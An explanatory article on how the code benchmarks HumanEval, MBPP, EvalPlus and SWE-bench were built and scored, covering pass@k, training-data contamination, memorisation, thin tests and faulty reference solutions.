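# Memorisation and the construction of code benchmarks: HumanEval, MBPP, EvalPlus and SWE-bench

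## What a code benchmark measures and what contamination means

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic marking. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, can write working programs. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text and code from the public web, and the best-known benchmarks are public too, so the training data may include the tasks or their answers. A high score may therefore reflect programming skill or recall of a published answer, and the score alone does not show which.

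Much of the research on this problem concerns four benchmarks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a set of 974 beginner-level Python tasks collected from crowdworkers at Google. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates many more test inputs for existing problems. Its extended version of HumanEval catches wrong programs that had passed the original tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of the same name that uses whole projects instead of short functions, with 2,294 tasks drawn from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source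 Python projects. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 of these tasks.

### The parts of a task

Every task in these sets has a prompt, a reference solution that the makers supply as correct, and tests. In HumanEval, the prompt is the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, followed by a description in words. An MBPP prompt is usually one sentence plus three example checks, which are also the tests that decide the mark. In SWE-bench, the model receives the text of a bug report and the project's code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. The reference solution, known as the gold patch, is the repair that human developers merged.

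A scoring program then runs the model's code against the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps faulty or malicious code from damaging the machine. A SWE-bench answer has to pass both tests that failed before the repair and regression tests, which check that the rest of the project still works.

Judging code by running it is called functional correctness. Earlier work mostly compared the output with the reference solution as text, often using BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts the short word sequences two texts share. Suppose the reference is `return a + b`. The answer `return a - b` differs by one character but is wrong, while `return sum([b, a])` looks different but is right for any two numbers. When Chen and colleagues computed BLEU for their model's HumanEval answers, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Austin and colleagues found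 little correlation on MBPP between BLEU and solving the task, and pointed out that renaming variables can reduce the textual overlap. Textual scores still have secondary uses. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a system for generating code in several languages, uses a descendant of BLEU to monitor training stability but never to select a model.

Functional correctness is only as reliable a measure as the tests used to check it, which can pass incorrect programs if they check too little and fail correct ones if they are too specific. A more important limitation for the question of memorisation is that running a program does not show where it came from, so a copied reference solution passes just as an original one does.

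### Counting passes: pass@k

Models usually generate code with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield a correct program once and a broken one the next time. The standard score, pass@k, is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all of a problem's tests. The score depends heavily on k. Codex, the OpenAI model for which Chen and colleagues built HumanEval, solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. MBPP's early headline figure of 59.6% counted a problem as solved if any of 80 samples passed, so it isn't comparable to a one-sample score.

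Drawing exactly k programs and checking whether one passes gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n, counted the c programs that passed, and averaged the following expression over all problems:

$$1 - \frac{C(n-c,\,k)}{C(n,\,k)}$$

Here the binomial coefficient C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no passing program. If a problem has n = 10 samples, of which c = 3 pass, then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from ten, and 21 of them use only the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

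*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* proves in an appendix that the formula above is correct on average. If each sample passes independently with true probability p, then c follows a binomial distribution. Averaging the fraction over that distribution makes the binomial coefficients cancel and leaves (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the chance that k fresh samples all fail. A simpler method uses the observed pass rate, 0.30, to compute 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵, which gives 0.832, but its estimates are too low on average. It amounts to drawing five programs from the pool of ten with replacement, so the same failure can turn up twice. The usual score on SWE-bench is simply the percentage of tasks that a model resolves.

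### Exposure, memorisation, inflation and learning

From here on, contamination means the presence of benchmark tasks or answers, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition of the term. Some contamination comes from material that was public before the benchmark existed, such as the original bug fixes behind SWE-bench. Publishing the benchmark adds another source, as people copy, rewrite and discuss its tasks.

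A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training data. The data cannot include a bug fix written after that date, which is why Jimenez and colleagues proposed testing models on newer issues. It may still contain an older, equivalent task. If a fix predates the cutoff, the date alone does not show whether the training data included it.

A model has memorised training material if it can reproduce it but could not have worked it out from the prompt. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models emit training text word for word more when they are larger, when the training data repeats the text, and when the prompt is longer. But output that matches training text is weak evidence of memorisation if the text was easy to derive. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues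 (2025) give the example of a model that adds two numbers correctly without having seen that sum.

Their remedy is to subtract whatever a reference model, standing for general knowledge, could already predict:

$$\text{mem}(x) \approx \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Here p is the probability that a model assigns to the text x. If the reference model gives a ten-line solution a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the tested model gives it 2⁻¹², the tested model holds 48 bits of information specific to that text. If the solution is so obvious that both models give it 2⁻¹², the tested model holds none. The idea is right for code benchmarks but would be awkward to apply. In their experiments on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on all of the tested model's data and much more, and any such model might also have memorised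 HumanEval.

Score inflation is the part of a score that would disappear if the model had not been exposed to the tasks. Measuring it directly requires a comparison with the same model trained without those tasks, which usually does not exist. Inflation can be much smaller than exposure. Suppose a model solves 130 of HumanEval's 164 problems and had 60 of those 130 in its training data. If the same model trained without those 60 would still solve 50 of them, the inflation is ten problems, or about 6 percentage points, even though the training data included more than a third of the benchmark.

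Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, showed that how much a model memorises test items does not determine how much its test score is inflated. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled test items, then compared its results on those items and on others they had held back. In one run the model was 15 percentage points better at filling in the labels of the items it had seen, yet after fine-tuning (a further round of training on the task itself) its advantage on the test was below one point. When the test items came early in training, the advantage on the test reached 17 points and exceeded the measured memorisation. These were small models sorting sentences into categories, so the figures do not carry over to code, but the lack of a fixed link between recall and benefit probably does.

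Legitimate learning is anything a model picks up in training that also helps on tasks it has not seen, such as Python syntax or a standard way to search a list. Exposure to a benchmark can produce some of this too, so some cases are hard to classify.

### Three hard cases

In the first case, a model has been trained on a thousand examples of "reverse a string", which Austin and colleagues gave as an example of a task that "surely will be represented in the training data". The model has been exposed to the task but need not have memorised the answer, because anyone who knows Python would write the usual solution, `s[::-1]`, from the prompt. Whether the score is inflated depends on which training data one imagines removing. The model would do just as well without MBPP's own copy of the task. It might fail if every string reversal ever posted were removed, but it would then also lack something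 that every working programmer knows.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, put numbers on this kind of case. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the one is enough to solve the other, however different the wording. Every MBPP test item had such a duplicate in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half of MBPP:

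| Training material | Accuracy on the half used | Accuracy on the other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% (all items) | 46.4% (all items) | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on exact copies mostly inflated scores. Training on equivalent tasks worded differently improved results on unseen MBPP problems and even on HumanEval, though standard errors of three to four points make the size of these gains uncertain. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, the gains extended to unseen items from the same set but not to a related test. For a common task such as string reversal, "legitimate learning" seems the right label. But a high MBPP score then shows that a model can do common tasks and is little evidence that it can do uncommon ones. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this may be all some developers want, since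 one way to make a useful model is to train it on every common task.

A model can see a task in training without detectably memorising it, and the exposure can leave its score with little or no inflation. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted multiple-choice benchmark questions into training data and then kept training on clean text. A small model lost its advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times after further training on five times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, which is roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) per model parameter. In OLMo-7B, a larger model, four exposures raised accuracy by 17 points on average, and continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain.

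A failed recall test does not show that an exposed model's score is uninflated. Carlini and colleagues found that recall depends on the prompt, and in Magar and Schwartz's early-exposure runs a model benefited from more than it could explicitly reproduce. If a developer fine-tunes on benchmark-like data at the very end of training, the model also sees no clean text afterwards on which to forget that data. A model that was exposed to a benchmark but fails the recall test is therefore accurately described as "exposed, inflation unknown".

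The last case is a model that knows Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, but wasn't trained on the benchmark. Learning Django from manuals, tutorials and ordinary use of the code is legitimate. However, some SWE-bench tasks come from Django itself. Each of these tasks gives the model an old version of the code, but later versions containing the fix are on the public web, so a model can learn the answer without training on anything labelled SWE-bench.

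Two examples in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) show how gradual the boundary is. In one task, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which is not explicitly required in the problem statement. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter arrived in Django around version 4.1. A present-day Django developer might know that, but someone fixing the issue at the time could not have. In another task, GPT-5.2 received only the task's number and a fragment of its description, which mentioned a missing username. It named the right file and method, and produced the condition `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, although the model put the condition before a fallback step that precedes it in the real fix. The condition itself matches, including the password check, which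 the fragment did not mention.

How much leakage a study reports depends on where it draws this line. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested what models could recall about SWE-bench Verified tasks before seeing any project files. For each model, more than 65% of tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, but the share for which a model recalled patch or test content was much lower, with a reported floor of 18%. Someone who knows Django well could often guess which file a bug report concerns, but would find it much harder to guess the changed lines.

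### What depends on the distinction

People mostly use benchmark scores to compare models, which stops working once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated only when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest that the benchmark allows. They found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks. HumanEval is a standard example, with top models above 90% according to Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering*. If we treat its 164 problems as independent draws, two models near 95% must differ by almost five points before the gap is statistically significant. If one model's score were inflated by three points, their ranking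 could reverse without anyone noticing.

Models may saturate a benchmark because they have mastered its tasks, so saturation is not itself a sign of contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found no protective effect against saturation from keeping test data private, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the point.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that benchmark results inform the company's decisions about deployment and safety, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models. An inflated score could lead a company to trust a model with private code, on which it will do worse. Treating every exposed task as worthless causes the opposite error. If a model would have solved most of those tasks anyway, it is as capable as its score suggests, and someone assessing its risks would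 underrate it. Spiesberger and colleagues worry that their own results will be read this way, and describe benchmark gains as confounded rather than illusory.

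## Newly written problems: HumanEval and MBPP

The most direct way to keep a benchmark's answers out of a model's training data is to write new problems. HumanEval and MBPP, both from 2021, do this, but HumanEval is stricter about it. OpenAI's engineers and researchers wrote the HumanEval problems themselves, while Google had crowdworkers write the MBPP problems and let them consult the internet.

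### How OpenAI built HumanEval

OpenAI trained Codex on Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories, which already held answers to many well-known exercises. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Codeforces problems also make up part of APPS, a benchmark that other researchers had just proposed, so a model trained on GitHub could have seen APPS answers before being tested. Chen and colleagues wanted problems whose solutions were not already on GitHub, so they wrote 164 by hand.

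Each prompt consists of a signature (the function's first line) and a docstring (the description in words), and the model has to write the body. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OpenAI HumanEval* lists all 164 problems as test problems, with none for training.

One of the problems asks for the sum of the odd numbers that stand in even positions of a list. The docstring gives three examples, and according to one of them the list `[5, 8, 7, 1]` should produce 12. Python counts positions from 0, so the even positions hold 5 and 7. Both are odd, and they add up to 12. In another example, `[30, 13, 24, 321]`, the even positions hold 30 and 24, so the answer is 0. Someone who counted positions from 1 would get 1 for the first list, which means that the example settles a question the description leaves open. A correct body fits on one line:

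```python
return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

Here `lst[::2]` takes every second item, starting with the first, and `x % 2 == 1` keeps the odd ones. Any introductory course covers both steps, but few programmers will ever have needed this combination. The largest Codex model passed the tests with 17% of its samples on this problem, and with 90% on one that only asks for 1 to be added to every number in a list. Its pass rate was 0.5% on a third problem, which gives a function that scrambles a string by rotating each group of three characters, so that "abc" becomes "bca", and asks for the function that undoes this. The easier problems are also the more common ones, so these pass rates can't show whether Codex failed because of difficulty or unfamiliarity.

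### How Google built MBPP

Austin and colleagues had an internal pool of crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python write the problems for MBPP. For each problem, a worker wrote a short statement, a self-contained function that solves it, and three tests that the function passes. The median solution is five lines long. When the researchers labelled 100 random problems by topic, 58 were mathematical and 43 involved lists, with some counted under both.

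The tests are `assert` statements, which stop a Python program with an error if a condition is false. One task is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. 73 qualifies, since its reverse is 37 and twice 37 is 74, so one of the tests is `assert check(73) == True`. The prompt includes the tests, so the model can also get the function's name and inputs from them, which the one-sentence description usually leaves out.

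The first version had many flaws. For example, one worker asked for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle" without saying what kind of squares. Austin and colleagues went through part of the set by hand and fixed or dropped faulty problems, which left 426 that they considered sound. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited ones. Better wording and tests raised the score by 16 percentage points, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

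Hand-checking did not remove every flaw. The published hand-checked set has 427 problems, one more than the paper reports, and Spiesberger and colleagues found bugs in the solutions or tests of six of them. In *MHPP* (2024), which introduces a harder set of Python problems, Dai, Lu and colleagues examined the errors that strong models such as GPT-4 made on MBPP's test problems. They attributed 18.8% of those errors to unclear descriptions, missing constraints or incorrect tests in the benchmark.

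### A benchmark with its own training problems

Google published MBPP in four parts. The table takes their sizes from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mostly Basic Python Problems (mbpp)* and their task numbers from the loading script that Hugging Face distributes.

| Part | Task numbers | Full set | Hand-checked set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (worked examples shown before the question) | 1–10 | 10 | 7 |
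| Test | 11–510 | 500 | 257 |
| Validation (for choices made during development) | 511–600 | 90 | 43 |
| Fine-tuning | 601–974 | 374 | 120 |

A developer who trains on the 374 fine-tuning problems is training on benchmark tasks, but the benchmark's makers permit this and the test problems are separate. When Austin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on these problems for only 100 steps, the share of test problems solved rose by about 10 points at most model sizes. Two later models could therefore differ by 10 points because one developer used the fine-tuning problems and the other didn't, so comparing them means little unless both developers report what they did. The models also need to be tested with the same worked examples, because Google's largest model solved about 60% of the problems with one set and far fewer with many others.

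The division also depends on evaluators respecting it. Suppose a model solves 60% of unfamiliar MBPP problems and 90% of those it was fine-tuned on. If someone tests it on all 427 hand-checked problems, 120 of which belong to the fine-tuning part, it will score 68%, which is 8 points too high even though nobody leaked a test problem.

The labels also do not keep test problems out of data that developers collect in bulk. Hugging Face's loading script reads the full set from a single file and sorts the problems into splits by problem number. Anyone who downloads that file for its training problems also gets the 500 test problems.

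### The argument from novelty

The case for trusting a score on newly written problems has three steps:

1. People wrote the problems afresh for the benchmark.
2. The problems and their answers are therefore absent from the model's training data.
3. A model that passes the tests has therefore worked out the answers, so its score shows programming ability.

In a caption to three sample problems from HumanEval, Chen and colleagues say that writing problems by hand is "not a guarantee for problem novelty". They claim only that nobody used a program to copy the problems from existing sources. A person can still write down a familiar exercise from memory. HumanEval includes a function called `is_prime`, for example, which checks whether a number is prime. Students have been writing this function for decades, even if the docstring's wording is original.

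Although `is_prime` is a familiar problem, only three of the eight Codex samples that Chen and colleagues print are correct. Four of the five failures treat 1 as prime, even though the docstring includes 1 as a non-prime example. These programs check for divisors from 2 upwards, find none for 1 and return `True`. Beginners often make the same mistake, so Codex may have reproduced a common faulty version from its training data.

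The claim that the problems are new is much weaker for MBPP. Dai and colleagues found many of its test problems on open websites such as the programming tutorial site GeeksforGeeks. A leakage detection tool flagged 65.4% of the test problems. Dai and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because Google allowed internet references and did not filter out questions that workers took straight from websites. They searched about three years after MBPP's release, so some of the matching pages may have been copied from MBPP. A problem's presence on the web also does not prove that a particular model trained on it.

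The first task in MBPP was probably borrowed from an online tutorial. It asks for the minimum-cost path through a grid. The reference solution is almost the same as the code in GeeksforGeeks' *Python Program for Min Cost Path*, with the same variables `R`, `C` and `tc` and the same loops in the same order. The main difference is the function's name, `min_cost` in MBPP and `minCost` in the tutorial. MBPP's first test also uses the tutorial's example grid, whose answer is 8, and the other two tests use that grid with 1 or 2 added to every number. The tutorial page is dated June 2022, after MBPP's release, so the date alone does not show which version came first. But Google let its workers use the web, and it seems far more likely that one of them adapted a tutorial than that the site copied a benchmark.

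MBPP also contains smaller traces of web sources. Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, read 261 MBPP prompts and found a web address or other reference in 6.1% of them. Austin and colleagues noticed functions that take a list and its length as separate inputs. This is pointless in Python, where a program can get the length from the list, but normal in the language C, so some workers had probably translated solutions written for C programmers.

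### Google's check for overlap

Austin and colleagues recognised that some of their problems might be in the training data, because very simple tasks were bound to occur there in some form and workers might have used web pages that the model had also trained on. To see how serious this was, they compared the reference solutions with the training data line by line.

They first removed spaces from the beginning and end of each line. They ignored any line that appeared more than twice in MBPP, since lines such as `continue` occur in many programs. Then they counted how many lines of each reference solution appeared in each training document, excluding conversations and anything not in English. For every problem, they kept the document with the most matches.

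In 32 of the 974 problems (3.3%), more than half of the solution's lines appeared in the best-matching document. For 91.5% of the problems, only one or two lines overlapped. The researchers concluded that there was little overlap and that memorisation was therefore less likely to explain their results.

This is a reasonable test for word-for-word copying. If the tutorial code for the minimum-cost path problem had been in the training data with the same spacing, the check should have found it. But a line counts as a match only if every character is the same, so small changes, such as writing `range(1, m + 1)` where MBPP has `range(1, m+1)`, can hide a copy.

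Renaming a variable has a larger effect, because the name may appear in every line that matters. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, give an example from The Stack, a public collection of source code. One MBPP task asks whether all the numbers in a list are different. The reference solution removes duplicates and checks whether the length has changed:

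`if len(data) == len(set(data)):`

The Stack contains a function that does the same with a graph:

`if len(graph) == len(set(graph)):`

The functions have different names, and one returns `True` or `False` where the other returns 1.0 or 0.0. Google's method would find no significant matching lines. Riddell and colleagues used a plagiarism detector that compares program structure and ignores names, and it gave the pair a similarity of 93 out of 100. In another case, The Stack holds a near-copy of an MBPP solution in which most lines begin with `#`, which marks a comment in Python and would be enough to make an exact comparison miss the match.

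Restructuring has the same effect, because replacing a loop with a one-line expression or splitting a function in two can leave no line intact. A tutorial that explains the method in English or solves the problem in Java would also count as no overlap, although a model could learn the answer from either. Because the check kept only the best-matching document for each problem, it could not detect a solution whose lines were spread across several pages.

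The measure can also count matches that are not copies. Three matching lines are more than half of a five-line function, and two programmers can write the same three lines independently. The 3.3% is therefore a rough estimate of how many problems had near-verbatim copies in the data, and a poor estimate of how many had an equivalent there.

It also applies to only one set of training data. Google trained its models on web pages, including tutorials and question-and-answer sites, but did not specifically include source code files. A model trained on GitHub, as Codex was, could have encountered the same solutions far more often. Riddell and colleagues later searched public training corpora, allowing for renaming and small edits, and found matches for 3.6% to 20.8% of the solutions in HumanEval and MBPP.

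The argument is weaker still for later models. OpenAI collected Codex's GitHub data in May 2020, the year before it released HumanEval, so that data could not include copies of the published benchmark. But OpenAI published the problems on GitHub, and according to HumanEval's Hugging Face card, future collections of GitHub code will probably include them. In an example from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a model answered HumanEval's problem 66 and then wrote out problem 67, including a misspelling from the original.

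### From passing tests to programming ability

A model can pass a problem's tests without solving the problem, even if the problem is absent from the training data. One MBPP task asks whether a given number is a Woodall number, a member of the sequence 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on. Of the three numbers in the tests, only 383 belongs to the sequence. Google's model wrote a function that accepts only 383. The prompt contained the tests, so the model could write this function without having memorised anything.

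Austin and colleagues found that the model rarely copied answers from the tests in its prompt. Consistent with this, it solved only three fewer problems when they gave it one test instead of three. A more common weakness was that the tests covered too few cases, and the researchers' extra "challenge" tests exposed some wrong programs that had passed the original ones.

Training data can also influence an answer without containing the problem. Austin and colleagues describe tasks that resemble more common ones. In one of them, the model had to find the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, so that 1, 9 and 4 give 941. The model instead returned the largest digit, 9, which is the answer to a much more common exercise. Training data can therefore lower a benchmark score as well as raise it, and an unusual problem that resembles a common one may be harder for a model than a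 problem unlike any it has seen.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested Codex on problems that were more certain to be new. They took 13 simple operations on text, such as converting it to lowercase or removing every third character, and chained them together into longer tasks. Each operation is ordinary, but hardly anyone will have published a solution to a particular long chain. Each added operation cut the share of correct Codex programs by a factor of two to three. At that rate, a model that succeeds on 40% of two-step tasks would succeed on between 4% and 10% of four-step tasks, whereas a person who can program two steps in a row can generally program four. Codex's success on short functions was therefore a poor guide to its performance on longer ones, even when memorisation could play little part.

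### The first scores

Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, well ahead of the other models OpenAI tested. GPT-3, the general language model from which OpenAI developed Codex, solved none. GPT-J, an openly available model whose training data included some GitHub code, solved 11.4%.

Chen and colleagues also report 37.7% for Codex-S, a version trained further on standalone functions. Its training problems included about 10,000 from contest and interview preparation websites, which the researchers rewrote in a format similar to HumanEval's, and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects. The gain of 9 points is similar to the 10 points that Google's models gained from MBPP's fine-tuning problems. Most of Codex-S's gain is probably legitimate learning, but Chen and colleagues compare some HumanEval problems to simple interview questions, so a few of the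 10,000 may have been close equivalents of test problems.

Google's 59.6% on MBPP is not directly comparable with Codex's result, which is about half as high, because Google allowed 80 attempts per problem. In similar runs, only 15% to 17% of individual samples were correct. For many of the problems counted as solved, only one or two of the 80 samples passed.

Scores this low made widespread memorisation unlikely, because a model that had memorised most of HumanEval's reference solutions would have solved far more than 28.8% of the problems. That reasoning no longer applied by 2024, when Dai and colleagues cited a score of 91.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. By then, HumanEval's problems and answers had been on GitHub for three years.

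## More tests for the same problems: EvalPlus

A model can also score well with wrong programs, because HumanEval has fewer than ten tests per problem on average and MBPP has three. EvalPlus keeps the problems and adds many more tests to each. Its scores better reflect whether programs are correct, but the extra tests do little about memorisation.

### Wrong programs that pass

One MBPP task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. In all three tests, the character occurs exactly twice. For example, removing "l" from "hello" should give "heo". Every program that Google's best model wrote for this task deleted all occurrences of the character, and so passed. Austin and colleagues then added a test with the string "hellolloll", which should become "helollol". The model's programs turn it into "heoo".

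To see how common such cases were, they picked 50 of the 500 test problems and wrote challenge tests designed to break wrong programs. The model solved 33 of the 50 (66%) under the original tests and 29 (58%) once the challenge tests were added, so about 12% of the 33 problems had been wrongly counted as solved. With only 33 problems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 28%. The share of wrong programs was probably higher, because a problem counted as solved if any one of the model's samples passed.

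The Woodall-number program described above, which returns `True` only for 383, is an extreme case. One more test using 63 or 895 as input would have caught it.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a DeepMind system for programming contests, reports many false positives (wrong programs that pass the tests) in HumanEval too. The DeepMind researchers made new tests for CodeContests, their own set of contest problems, by randomly altering the inputs of existing tests. This cut the false positive rate from 62% to 4%.

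*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, by Liu, Xia and colleagues, went further than the two earlier results by repairing HumanEval itself. It describes itself as the first study of inadequate tests in code benchmarks, which is an overstatement given those earlier results.

### How EvalPlus makes its tests

A test needs an input and the output that a correct program should return. EvalPlus generates the inputs automatically and gets the outputs by running the reference solution.

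EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT for test inputs. The prompt contains the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction, such as a request for corner cases in the same format. Three such prompts yield about 30 "seed" inputs per problem. ChatGPT can meet conditions that random generation rarely satisfies, for example that a string must be a palindrome. But it is too slow and expensive to write thousands of inputs, so EvalPlus makes the rest by altering the seeds.

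Liu and colleagues call this step type-aware mutation, because the alteration depends on the type of data. EvalPlus raises or lowers a number by 1. In a string, it removes, repeats or changes a section. In a list, it removes or repeats an item, inserts an altered item, or replaces an item with an altered one. Each valid new input joins the pool and can be altered again, so the list `[6, 8, 1]` might become `[6, 8, 1, 1]` and then `[6, 9, 1, 1]`. The target is 1,000 additional inputs per problem, with a time limit of one hour.

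Some of these inputs break the rules of the problem. For example, if a function should return the nth prime number, subtracting 1 from n = 1 gives 0, which has no right answer, so two correct programs may respond differently. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 problems. A contract is a condition such as `assert n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates it.

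CodeContests shows the risk of skipping this step. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that in 35 of 122 problems, some of the solutions CodeContests lists as correct failed its own tests. Some tests used altered inputs that broke the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specified a positive number. Others accepted only one of several valid answers.

EvalPlus next runs the model's program and the reference solution on every remaining input and compares the outputs, a method called differential testing. The outputs must match exactly, except for a small tolerance on decimal numbers. A program also fails if it exceeds a test's time limit, which in the paper's setup is four times the reference solution's running time or 200 milliseconds, whichever is longer.

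Running all these tests on many samples takes time, so EvalPlus also offers a reduced set. For each test, it records which branches of the reference solution the test runs, which small deliberate bugs it exposes, and which wrong programs from other models it catches. A greedy set-cover algorithm then repeatedly picks the test that covers the most remaining items, until it has covered everything the full set covers. Suppose test A catches wrong programs 1 to 4, test B catches 4, 5 and 6, and test C catches only 6. The algorithm picks A, then B, and drops C.

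The reduced set has 16.1 tests per problem and works almost as well as the full one. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original HumanEval tests, 76.2% on the full new set and 78.0% on the reduced set. When Liu and colleagues chose tests only by which branches they run, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. Covering every branch is a weak standard because a test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault. When they chose tests only by which wrong programs they catch, the score fell to 78.7%, close to the reduced set's 78.0%.

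### A wrong answer to problem 58

HumanEval's problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The program that Liu and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT collects the common elements in a list called `common_elems` and sorts it. It should then return that list, but its last line, `return list(set(common_elems))`, converts the list to a set and back, apparently to remove duplicates that are no longer there. A Python set does not keep its elements in sorted order, so this undoes the sorting.

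The original tests did not expose the mistake. One of them runs the program on `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`, and the program happens to return the correct answer, `[2, 3]`. Python's standard implementation stores a small set in a table with eight slots and puts a small whole number in the slot that matches its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2 and 3 go into slots 2 and 3, so they come out in order.

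One of EvalPlus's new tests compares `[6, 8, 1]` with itself. Because 8 leaves no remainder, it goes into slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6, and the program returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`. An experienced programmer reading the code would spot the error, but none of OpenAI's tests caught it.

### Scores on HumanEval+

HumanEval+, the extended benchmark, has 764.1 tests per problem on average, about 80 times as many as the original. Liu and colleagues count 9.6 tests per problem in the original, more than the 7.7 that OpenAI reports. The tests for four of the original problems check the program on over 100 random inputs, and without those four problems the average is 7.3.

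Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and almost all scores fell. The largest relative reductions were 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. With one fixed answer per problem, for example, InCoder-6.7B fell from 15.9% to 12.2%, a relative reduction of 23% but only 3.7 percentage points, or six problems.

The order of the leading models changed as well:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Drop in points |
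|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 |

Phind-CodeLlama, an openly available model, solved three fewer problems than ChatGPT on the old tests and six more on the new ones. Either gap could easily be chance, though Liu and colleagues describe the change as a corrected ranking. The fall in GPT-4's score is better evidence that the old tests were weak. Of its 145 programs that had passed the old tests, 20 (14%) failed the new ones, a rate close to Google's estimate for MBPP.

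Slides for the same paper, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show lower pass rates on 156 of the 164 problems. One cause given in the slides is slow code. Several problems involve computing terms of Fibonacci-like sequences, and a program that repeatedly recomputes earlier terms can exceed the time limit even though its logic is correct.

### Errors in the reference solutions

The expected outputs come from the reference solutions, so an error in one of them would invalidate any comparison that relied on it. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote their own solutions to all the HumanEval problems and compared them with OpenAI's on the generated inputs. They found defects in 18 of OpenAI's solutions (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled corner cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

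Problem 124 asks whether a date is valid. OpenAI's original solution rejects any date that meets the condition `month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. This condition should apply only to months with 30 days, but Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so it is true for any day above 30, whatever the month. The function therefore rejects 31 December 1999 and every other 31st. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix the error, which none of the original tests revealed.

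EvalPlus replaced the faulty solutions, but its own additions also needed repairs. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists later corrections to contracts, test inputs and reference solutions. A score on HumanEval+ therefore depends on the version used. SWE-bench Verified also has faulty tests, even though people checked its tasks by hand.

### MBPP+

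The same team later extended MBPP. They started from the 427 problems that Google had checked by hand, because many of the others had confusing descriptions or broken tests. They checked the 427 again, kept 399 and corrected wrong reference solutions. The average number of tests per problem rose about 35-fold, from 3.1 to 108.5.

In April 2024, the EvalPlus team removed another 21 problems because the tests inherited from MBPP were wrong, which left 378. According to the project page, users should expect pass@1 scores to be about 4 points higher after this and other corrections. Removing 21 unsolvable problems would raise scores by roughly that much, since a model that solves 284 problems scores 71% out of 399 and 75% out of 378. Equally good models can therefore differ by 4 points on MBPP+ if one was scored before the update and the other after.

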